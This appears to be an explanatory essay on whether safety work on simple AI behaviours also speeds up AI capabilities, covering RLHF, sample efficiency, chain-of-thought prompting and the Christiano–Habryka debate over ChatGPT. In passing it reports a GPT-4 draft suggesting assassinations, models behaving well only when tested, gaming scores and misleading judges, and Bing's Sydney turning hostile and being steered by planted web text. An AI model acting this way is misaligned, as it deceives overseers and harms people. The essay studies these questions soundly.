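# Does making AI safe at simple tasks also make it more capable?

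## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents or misuse. Capabilities research extends what those systems can do. Companies and funders often treat the two as separate, and some people go into safety research because they think capabilities are advancing too fast. Other researchers doubt that the two can be separated. They hold that teaching an AI system to do even a simple task safely makes it more capable, and that the methods involved are likely to speed up AI development in general.

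If a household robot cleans floors well but occasionally harms a child in the room, most people would call fixing that fault safety work, because the purpose is to prevent injuries. But the same repair also makes the robot sellable, since hardly anyone would have bought it before and many people might buy it afterwards.

Whether the repair was also capabilities work depends partly on what had gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by the point at which the design failed, using an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The same scheme fits the household robot. The designers may have rewarded it only for clean floors, so that nothing in its training discouraged it from running into a child its cameras had clearly detected. They may have known what they wanted but been able to check only a few of its runs, from which the robot learned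 the wrong lesson. Or the robot may have trained in homes without small children and mistaken a crawling baby for a heap of laundry.

Another, cruder repair leaves the robot's training alone and stops its motors whenever something warm comes close. Amodei and colleagues describe the same method in robot helicopters, where engineers program a fixed climbing manoeuvre that takes over near the ground. They write that it works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

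### Two senses of capability

In this debate, "capability" can mean either ability or usefulness. Ability is the range of things a system can do, and usefulness is how well people can get what they want by using it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper on how public bodies should support safety work, uses the word in roughly the first sense. Under its definition, a system is more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set.

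The motor cut-off adds nothing to the robot's abilities and may even reduce them, since a robot that keeps stopping cleans less floor. But it makes the robot more useful, because a family can now switch it on. Changing the reward also makes the robot more useful without adding an ability. The robot could already see the child and steer, and the new training only changes how it uses those skills. Teaching it to tell a baby from laundry does add an ability, and the manufacturer could put the improved vision into a warehouse robot or a drone that has nothing to do with children. So all the repairs are capabilities work if "capabilities" means usefulness, but only some of them are if it means ability.

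Even this depends on how one describes the task. The dangerous robot was already good at "clean the floor" but bad at "clean the floor without hurting anyone", so under the second description every successful repair improves performance at a task, as Guest and colleagues' definition requires. The same difficulty affects the word "alignment", which Guest and colleagues define as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. The opening post of an online discussion, *Alignment and capabilities*, gives the example of chess. Programmers intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is better aligned by that definition and also plainly more capable.

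One reply in that discussion avoids the problem by defining alignment more strictly, so that it covers only methods that keep working once an AI is far more capable than people. This makes the boundary sharper, but it excludes most repairs to present-day systems, including those to the household robot, and the claim is about those repairs.

### The three parts of the claim

The claim is really three claims, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

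**Performing a simple task safely is a capability.** A simple behaviour here is something narrow and easily described that a model should do or avoid, such as following an instruction or not describing an injury. If capability means usefulness, this part of the claim is true almost by definition, provided people want the behaviour. If it means ability, researchers can test the claim by training a model on the behaviour and checking whether its scores in mathematics or programming rise, fall or stay the same.

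**The work is likely to improve sample efficiency, which is a drawback.** Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from each example. Safety researchers have a particular reason to want more of it, because much of what they try to teach depends on human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. But a method that lets a system learn from few judgements might also let it learn faster in general. An advance in general ability that is a side effect of safety research is called a capabilities externality. The textbook section *Safety and general capabilities* advises safety researchers to watch for such effects and to choose work that advances safety faster than general ability. This policy is a form of differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

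**Safety research far from machine learning may or may not make AI more capable.** The usual example is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed reasoning. Most of its researchers don't train models, so they are unlikely to improve an existing system by accident. But a good theory of how an agent should reason might one day help somebody build a better agent.

Safety research that needs no experiments on AI models is a small part of the field. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to score 477 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025 by how much their main results depended on advanced AI. The model placed 59 of them (12.4%) in the group that needed no such experiments. These scores measure how much safety research draws on AI capabilities, whereas the claim is about how much it contributes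 to them.

### How a language model learns

The household robot is imaginary. Much of the argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs text from web pages, books and computer code through a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text already contains the correct next word. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help it predict the next word.

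A pretrained model is often awkward to use. If a user types a question about the capital of France, the model may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because on many web pages one quiz question follows another. The developer therefore trains it further, usually by giving it a set of requests with good answers to imitate, and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In outline, RLHF goes like this:

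1. The model produces two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person reads the answers and marks the better one.
3. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer.
4. The language model produces a large number of new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely in future.

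The reward model saves labour because people can compare some thousands of answers in a reasonable time, and the reward model can then score millions. It only estimates how people would judge an answer, so a language model in training can drift towards answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers also use other AI models as judges and, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, software that checks the answers.

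After this training, the model answers the question about France. It very probably could have given the answer before, with the right text prompt, so the training seems to have improved its usefulness more than its ability. We would need experiments to find out how far this holds for harder tasks.

Guest and colleagues point out that developers have used RLHF for different purposes, including producing better summaries and making models decline harmful requests. They also describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4 with one round of RLHF to make it as helpful as possible and a later round to make it harmless. A tester who used the model between the two rounds reported that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Training the model to do what its user wanted had also made it easier to misuse.

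### Three kinds of sample efficiency

People who talk about sample efficiency may be counting different things, and the second part of the claim is hard to assess without knowing which.

Label efficiency measures how few human judgements a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose one reward model needs 50,000 comparisons to predict with 80% accuracy which answer people prefer, and another needs only 5,000. The second model is ten times as label-efficient.

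Trial efficiency measures how few attempts at acting in an environment a system needs to learn a task. A robot that learns to mop a kitchen in 200 attempts is more trial-efficient than one that needs 2,000. Safety researchers also care about the number of attempts, because an attempt can go badly wrong. Amodei and colleagues write that a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

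Pretraining efficiency measures how little text or other raw data a model needs in the first stage of training to reach a given level of performance. If one model predicts text as well after half a trillion words as another does after a trillion, it has twice the pretraining efficiency.

An improvement in one of these need not improve the others. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments in which a learner sees its reward on only a random 10% of its attempts, as might happen if a person had time to inspect one cleaned room in ten. A learner that ignored the uninspected rooms would have to clean about ten times as many to collect the same number of scores. Amodei and colleagues wanted a learner that used those rooms too, for instance by learning that visible dirt usually goes with a low score. Ideally it would learn almost as quickly as if someone had inspected every room. It would then need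 a tenth of the human judgements, but it would still clean about as many rooms in training as a fully supervised learner. Its label efficiency would rise tenfold and its trial efficiency would hardly rise at all, and the method would not obviously help a language model learn more from a page of text.

The same authors expected that a good solution would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general, apart from safety. This is an early, mild form of the second part of the claim. It was a prediction about reinforcement learning only, made by people who were recommending the research.

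### Why faster progress might be a cost

In most fields, people would welcome a side effect that improves the technology. Some see it as a drawback in AI because they believe that very powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and that finding out will take years, so faster progress would leave too little time.

The essay *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model. Some safety research is parallel, meaning that many people can divide it up and work at the same time. Other research is serial, and adding people does little to speed it up because each step has to wait for the one before. In the model, the serial part takes 25 years and the parallel part takes 900 years of labour. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work about as well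 as people, is 26 years away, the serial work finishes with a year to spare. Now suppose that a research programme completes all the parallel work but also brings AGI two years closer. The serial work then has only 24 of the 25 years it needs, so the programme has done more harm than good.

The conclusion depends on invented figures. If the serial work took ten years, the same bargain would be excellent. The essay bases its case for a long serial part on its reading of the history of science, in which fields have often needed a new generation of researchers to replace a bad set of concepts. This suggests that AI safety may need one too, but doesn't show that it does.

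Some people reject the premise that speed is bad for safety. Guest and colleagues mention the view that safety work will be easier later, when researchers can see what the dangerous systems look like and use advanced AI to help. They answer that the balance between safety and capabilities would still matter at some point, even if not now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that it was a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and that his company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

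Others consider the harm that slower progress could do. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes the acceleration of AI among the possible harms of safety work, and a commenter replied that safety work might also do harm by delaying the benefits of AI. Schmied thought such a delay unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which gives most weight to effects on the far future. Someone who gives more weight to patients waiting for a treatment could reasonably disagree, and no experiment on language models would settle the matter.

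Someone can agree that faster AI progress is harmful and still not worry much about safety research. One commenter on a recent post, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, takes this position, arguing that AI companies already put so much effort into general abilities that outsiders working on safety can add very little. This view judges safety work by its counterfactual speed-up, or how much sooner an advance came than it would have without that work. If a company would have found the same method a month later, the safety project sped up the advance by at most a month.

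## The case that safety work on simple tasks is capabilities research

### Reliable systems reach the market sooner

Once the household robot is safe enough to sell, its manufacturer can spend the income on building a better one. The commercial argument for the claim generalises from cases like this. It has four premises:

1. Buyers avoid AI systems that fail in dangerous or embarrassing ways.
2. Safety research on simple behaviours removes some of these failures earlier than companies would have removed them on their own.
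3. Sales, or the prospect of sales, bring money into AI development.
4. Developers spend much of that money on making systems more able.

If all four hold, safety research speeds up AI even when the repair adds nothing to a system's abilities. Even the crude motor cut-off would do this. Comparing a model's mathematics scores before and after a repair would miss the effect, because the extra ability would appear in a later model, funded by sales of the repaired one.

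The first premise is more convincing for robots than for chatbots. Many of a language model's mistakes only annoy the user, and people put up with them. When Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in spring 2022 for *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, the company's online service still offered the original GPT-3 alongside versions trained to follow instructions. The original, though more awkward to use, was already being sold, so the instruction training expanded an existing market.

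Critics mostly attack the second premise. They expect safety work to advance capabilities only slightly sooner than would have happened anyway, since a company already has a strong reason to fix a fault that costs it sales. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* answers that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so nobody can assume that someone else would soon have done the same work.

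### Systems that are safe until they are strong

Faster product releases would matter less if safety kept pace with them. The pessimistic version of the argument supposes that safety holds for weak systems but fails abruptly for strong ones. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls one form of this the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities extend to many new areas but the training that kept it well behaved does not. One possible trigger is the ability to recognise a test. A system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking until it gains this ability, after which it may behave well only during tests.

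In this scenario, early repairs let the manufacturer sell first robots that clean, then robots that cook and drive. Each release goes smoothly, so managers and regulators expect the next system, which is much more capable, to be safe as well. But it is unsafe, and the earlier repairs don't address the way it fails. Without those repairs, injuries would have kept the less capable robots off the market, and the more capable system would have come later, perhaps after researchers had understood the danger.

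Even managers who judge the danger correctly might release the system too early. They risk their own lives, but they don't bear the full loss to everyone else, including people not yet born, so they will accept a higher risk than humanity should. Safety research could lower the risk enough to satisfy them while leaving it far too high for the rest of the world.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. The total risk from a system is the chance that somebody releases it multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe once released. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of releasing a system that would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 2%. Safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe after release to 4%, but the system now looks acceptable, so the chance of release rises to 80%. The total risk is now 3.2%, although the system is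 five times safer. The research would have reduced the total risk if the chance of release had stayed below 50%.

The result changes if the company was likely to release the system anyway. If the chance of release was already 90%, research that made the system five times safer would reduce the total risk even if it also made release certain. The scenario therefore depends on the company otherwise holding back, and on no rival being ready to release something equally dangerous in its place.

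The case also depends on failures being abrupt. If they instead grow gradually as systems become stronger, each repair removes some harm, and a system whose goals are nearly right does less damage than one whose goals are badly wrong. The case is stronger if making strong AI safe is extremely hard, because a little more research then barely improves the chance of success but may still make weak products presentable. If the problem is moderately hard, the same research could determine whether strong AI is made safe.

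Both views predict a good safety record among weak systems, so we can't use such a record to decide which view is right. Some people conclude that safety research should continue in the meantime, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. Others doubt that stopping is easier, because a programme can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it.

### Systems that do what their developers want

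Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time left before very powerful AI arrives. A method that makes a system do what people want helps a company ship products that satisfy users. It also helps the company make internal tools that do what its engineers want, and the engineers use those tools to build the next AI system.

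Critch gives several examples. An obedient model can serve as a coding assistant on a dangerous AI project. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful model gives correct answers to someone trying to build an unsafe system.

For the argument to work, a safety method has to give developers more control over something they need, and they have to adopt it. Adoption is easier to believe. Critch notes that people once thought of AI helping to build AI as science fiction, and that by 2024 it was standard practice. How well a method meets the first condition depends heavily on the behaviour it targets. Better instruction-following helps with nearly any job an engineer might give a model, while training a model not to describe injuries has no obvious benefit for writing training code.

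"Almost always" is therefore a strong claim. Critch bases it on about fifteen years of following debates on the subject and thousands of hours of conversation, so it is an informed judgement, not a count of safety advances and their effects. One commenter offered exceptions, including tests for dangerous abilities and public demonstrations of how easily people can strip the safeguards from a model. Another replied that a company could keep such a demonstration private and use it to remove the safeguards. That would be misuse, but it would not necessarily bring powerful AI closer.

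The 2026 post on differential acceleration suggests that making models less able to notice when they are being tested is another exception, because it would improve safety tests but do little to improve a product. The post presents stopping models from gaming their scores as a less certain exception, since an assistant that honestly attempts its task is also a better research assistant.

Critch does not conclude that safety researchers should stop. He advises them to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. He was pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with AI. He also says that powerful AI could be more dangerous if it arrived late than if it arrived early, if by then the world had a huge stock of computers it could suddenly exploit. One can accept his argument that safety work speeds up AI without accepting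 that the work does harm.

The most direct reply along these lines came from a commenter, who argued that if an obedient AI helps its user do something terrible, alignment has succeeded and something else has gone wrong. Someone who thinks the larger danger is an AI nobody can steer should still want more obedience, even if it speeds up AI development somewhat. Another commenter proposed aligning AI to human flourishing rather than to its user's wishes, which would weaken the link between alignment and obedience. Critch shared that aim but replied that no purely technical field can ensure it without an account of how businesses and governments will use the results.

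### Shared bottlenecks and reusable methods

The post on differential acceleration argues against a proposal to make AI systems unusually good at the skills alignment research needs, such as philosophy, so that they can help with it. It argues that AI systems are bad at alignment research for much the same reasons they are bad at AI research in general. They weigh evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and become unreliable where nobody can check the answer. Progress on any of these problems would help both kinds of research.

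Some more ordinary safety work may also make systems more capable. To learn what people want from examples of their choices, a system may need a detailed model of human psychology. Such a model would be a new ability, and the system could use it to persuade people as well as to serve them.

Safety work on simple tasks can advance capabilities in two ways. A model trained on philosophy might itself become better at designing AI systems. Or its skills might stay narrow while a company applies the training method to AI design. An experiment showing that skills don't spread within one model is little evidence of whether companies will reuse the method.

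A commenter who works on making AI better at philosophy accepted that techniques spread by default, but said that much useful work needs no new technique. Researchers can record philosophers' discussions as training data, write test questions or adapt an existing method. The commenter compared this with teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A speaker could make a model far better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in English, even though the two tasks require mostly the same skills.

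The same commenter argued that some methods are useful mainly for subjects without checkable answers, such as philosophy, where training on another AI's judgements may be the best method available. Developers who want an AI to be better at mathematics can use software to check its answers, so they have little need for a fallible judge. The post's author replied that designing a new kind of neural network or training scheme also takes creative thinking, with no answer to check against. Another reader thought that progress in capabilities depends on a few specialised engineering skills and doubted that philosophical training would help much with those. None of them had an experiment that measured the effect of philosophical training on AI research.

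### Where "Let's think step by step" came from

The post's best-known example of a method with unexpectedly wide effects is the prompt "Let's think step by step". When users add it to a question, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The post describes the prompt as an apparently mild way to get more careful thought, and says it spread widely and led to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. For the example to show how safety work can advance capabilities, the method should have started with a narrow or protective purpose.

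Step-by-step reasoning in language models did start with fairly narrow tasks. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" while they did long addition or worked out what a computer program would do, but the aim was to make the models better at computation. In the same year, two researchers tried the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on GPT-3 and proposed it as an opening for many kinds of question. One of their examples asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 wrote out its steps but answered 27 instead of 81.

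*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested prompts that included a few worked solutions, eight in most of the mathematics tests. Adding these solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant helped much, which suggests that the models were using the written steps. The paper is about reasoning ability, and it suggests that the method might in principle work on any task that people can solve through language. It touches on safety only indirectly, by noting that written steps offer a partial view of how a model reached its answer.

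Kojima and colleagues then replaced the worked solutions with the sentence "Let's think step by step." With one version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic test MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The gain on MultiArith depended on the wording, since accuracy was only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." Kojima and colleagues presented the prompt from the start as one that worked across tasks, and hoped their paper would speed up the discovery of other broad abilities.

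The history therefore only partly supports the post. A small change in how people question a model can bring out a great deal of ability, which is a good reason to be careful with this kind of research. But the people who developed the method were trying to improve reasoning, and by 2022 they were trying to improve it across many tasks, so better capabilities were not an accidental side effect of safety research.

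The link to reasoning models is real but hard to measure. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites the prompt as background. Its own method went further by rewarding a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct final answers, without showing it how to reason. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. We can't infer from the citation how much later such models would have arrived if nobody had published the prompt.

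### How far narrow training spreads

The post also mentions that training on logic problems can improve a model's mathematics, and experiments have tested this directly. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the islanders' statements. A computer program can generate endless puzzles of this kind and check the answers.

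Xie and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. It earned points for a correct answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. On puzzles with eight islanders, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores also rose by 125% on AIME problems and by 38% on the AMC, another mathematics competition. These gains are relative, so a rise from 4% of answers correct to 9% would also be a gain of 125%.

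*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports much smaller effects on a different set of mathematics tests, where the model averaged 44.51% before training. Training on knights and knaves puzzles alone raised the average to 45.75%, training on zebra puzzles alone lowered it to 43.95%, and training on all seven types raised it to 48.17%. So some skill spread from logic to mathematics, but the amount depended heavily on which puzzles were used and how varied they were.

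*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison. The researchers compared a range of published models with their versions from before this type of training, and also trained their own models on single subjects. They found large gains on tasks that resembled the training. In other subjects the gains were inconsistent, and they could disappear when the subject required a different pattern of reasoning.

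The DeepSeek work includes a similar result. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero, which they trained only on reasoning tasks, was limited at writing and at answering general questions. During the development of its successor, a training stage focused on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised the score on an instruction-following test only from 71.7% to 72.0%.

All this agrees with what the commenter who works on philosophy had heard from capabilities researchers, that training a smaller model on one type of task usually doesn't generalise very far. They often said a philosophy dataset was too distant from what users ask for to help much. The commenter thought prompts that draw out longer reasoning were something of an exception.

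The post's author had said that successful examples of narrow improvement, with no general mechanism behind them, would change their mind. These experiments meet only the first condition. The skills often stayed close to the training tasks, but the method that produced them is general. It rewards a model for answers that software can check, so it works for any subject with checkable answers, and companies can reuse it even when each model's skills don't spread far.

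The experiments also concern reasoning, and none of them trained a model in a safety behaviour. Logic is closer to mathematics than refusing a harmful request is, so training in refusals might spread even less. But the same commenter believed that training models to follow instructions generalises quite well, and this is one of the simple behaviours the claim is about. The reply that narrow training stays narrow is therefore more convincing for refusals than for instruction-following.

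## The case that the overlap is small or worth accepting

Critics usually cite RLHF as their example of safety research that made AI more capable. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defends that work and, more broadly, safety research that makes systems more useful.

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. At OpenAI he considered testing it with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to human judges, and the first project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a version for language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of its members later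 applied it to them.

### Basic fixes before harder problems

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expects simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well until it can do harm faster than anyone can react. The remedies that interested him include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.

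Before 2017, though, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they saw little point in studying its deeper faults. His team couldn't build the more elaborate methods first, because those also learn from expensive feedback. He adds that a working system lets researchers test their predictions about what will go wrong, and that building one teaches them engineering they will need later. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, often dismisses safety plans as too complicated to work, but that some of those plans are hardly more complicated than RLHF in which AI assistants help the human raters.

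Some critics say that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to the judge but not harmful behavior that looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also use a deliberately weak judge and check its ratings with a stronger one, which gives them realistic cases of a model misleading its judge.

The objection he found most compelling was about timing. Most of the follow-up work went poorly on models as large as GPT-3 and began to work only on later ones. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on problems suited to small models. This considerably weakens his first argument, because an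 early basic fix is worth less if nobody can yet use it to study the harder problems.

### How much safety research can add

Christiano expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total progress in AI. Few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and each additional researcher in a crowded field adds less than the one before. Elsewhere, he roughly estimates that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding a tenth more researchers to work directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, partly because progress depends so much on computing power. These are guesses from general considerations, and he says the details of a particular case can overturn them.

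A related argument is that alignment is only part of what makes AI useful. A good assistant has to do what its user wants, but it also has to know things, reason well and run at a reasonable price. If alignment is only a small part of this, improving it can't account for much of the growth in AI. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his defence, and is one of the defence's main critics. Even he guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

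This reasoning works if each part of a product adds to its usefulness independently, but sometimes one missing part makes the whole product useless. The household robot could be 99% finished and still sell no units because it injures children. The missing 1% would then be worth as much to the manufacturer as all the rest, and safety research that supplied it could have a large effect on later investment. We therefore need to know how much work alignment took and whether the lack of it was holding back sales at the time.

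Christiano also argues that RLHF mattered little commercially when his team developed it, and that as it came to matter more, it also became more certain that someone else would develop it. One commenter replied that this made the work useless as well as harmless, because others would have produced the benefits too. The response was that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. The benefits and harms then both depend on timing, and the work was good on balance if safety researchers gained more from having the method early than companies did. Given his admission about the follow-up work, safety researchers gained less than he had hoped.

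### The overhang argument

Christiano doubts that holding back RLHF would have gained much time. He thinks people would have kept underestimating language models, so progress would have been slower for a while and then jumped when they realized their mistake. Researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang, and he thinks the harm from it cancels most of the benefit of the delay.

He applies the same reasoning to spending. He would prefer the training runs that produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as a whole, to cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion. A rich company could raise spending on a $1 billion run tenfold almost at once, but a hundredfold increase from $10 billion would cost a trillion dollars and take years to arrange.

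This argument rests on the belief that most effective safety work will happen once researchers have systems close enough to dangerous ones to show the problems. If so, slow progress near the end is worth more than slow progress at the start. Anyone who thinks safety depends on decades of serial research will value the early years just as much, and will think it a bad trade to give them up for more time later.

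*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the distinction the argument depends on. It argues that drawing out an existing model's hidden abilities means discovering them sooner, and that developers then build them into the next model. It adds that no one knows which abilities are safe in which model, since a technique that is harmless with GPT-3 may be harmful with GPT-4.

In the discussion of that post, one participant worked out that closing an overhang is clearly good if somebody is almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early doesn't lead to further advances, for instance by attracting money. Suppose everyone knew that dangerous AI was exactly twenty years away, and that pressing a button would deliver ten years of progress at once, followed by ten years with none and then the original course. Pressing it would give safety researchers better systems to study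 without bringing the danger closer. At the other extreme, the overhang might be the only remaining barrier to artificial general intelligence, and closing it would be a disaster.

RLHF arguably met the first condition. It is much harder to argue that it met the second, because ChatGPT did attract money.

### What RLHF added to ChatGPT

About two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, worked nearly as well. Habryka was "very confused" by this, as he regarded RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this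 effect to RLHF.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had made ChatGPT very easy to try and had trained it to talk to the public, whereas its earlier models mainly served software developers. Many people had also failed to notice how much the models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on well-written dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that GPT-4's release would probably have alerted people to the progress if ChatGPT hadn't.

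Comparing two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, comes close to a test. Both had the same base model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained the first to imitate good answers, including outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained the second with full RLHF, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, noticed a great improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another was unimpressed by 002 in several small Turing tests but found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

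The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI said its models might differ in their training data even when it used the same method. The earlier model had also learned from human ratings, and some participants called its training a kind of reinforcement learning. So a small gap between the two models suggests that the reward model added little, but it doesn't show that human feedback added little. RLHF research looks more influential if we credit it with the whole practice of collecting people's ratings and training on them.

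More evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In some conversations it called itself Sydney and turned hostile. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained the chatbot for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

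Others in the discussion thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though both lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, where users planted text to steer it. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so its underlying model also differed from ChatGPT's.

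One commenter suggested, calling it a pretty uninformed guess, that RLHF modestly improves a model's good answers and does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad answers. If this is right, the small gap between the two davinci models is compatible with the trouble with Sydney. RLHF would have added little ability but made a company much more willing to sell the product, as with the household robot.

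*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an overview of projects that advance both aims, lists several later attempts to simplify RLHF. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (2023), doesn't use a separate reward model. But it still trains on people's comparisons between answers, so its success is stronger evidence that RLHF's training process could be simplified than that imitation would have been enough.

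Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF without the earlier safety work. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had made ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial AI. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's circle. He discounted Anthropic's team because many of the company's staff came from OpenAI.

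### From billions of dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure absurd. He objected that if everyone assigned effects this large to every product and decision, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. Habryka explained that he was including internal spending at companies such as Google, and he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that it might vary by half from year to year and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, $50–125 billion of the variation depended on products, and the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT was only 8–20% of that.

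With a total that large, Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree. He also pointed out that his objection had been too strict, because independent causes add up by their variances, which are the squares of their typical effects. A hundred independent causes that each typically move investment by $10 billion would together typically move it by only $100 billion, because the positive and negative effects partly cancel.

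An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of Habryka's total. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release had sped things up by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into pursuing general intelligence, and therefore guessed that it would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

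| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Accepts about $10 billion if the total is $200–500 billion | About $10 billion at first |
| Effect of that money on progress | No extra weight | Three to five times that of ordinary AI investment |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT | One to four weeks | Eight to sixteen weeks |
| RLHF's share of the effect | Small, since good dialogues would have done about as well | At least half |
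| Whether others would have built RLHF | Yes, or something equally good | Doubtful |

On Habryka's figures, RLHF's part in ChatGPT was worth at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no percentage for RLHF's share, but if it were a tenth, his estimate for the release would put RLHF's part at one to three days. Their estimates for the release differ by a factor of four to eight, and the assumed difference in RLHF's share multiplies that gap by another five. The davinci comparison and the Sydney affair provide evidence about the share, but there is hardly any evidence about how to convert money into weeks.

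The effect also depends on total spending. One commenter thought $200–500 billion was much too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. If that were the whole market, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, worth about two months by Christiano's own rule of thumb.

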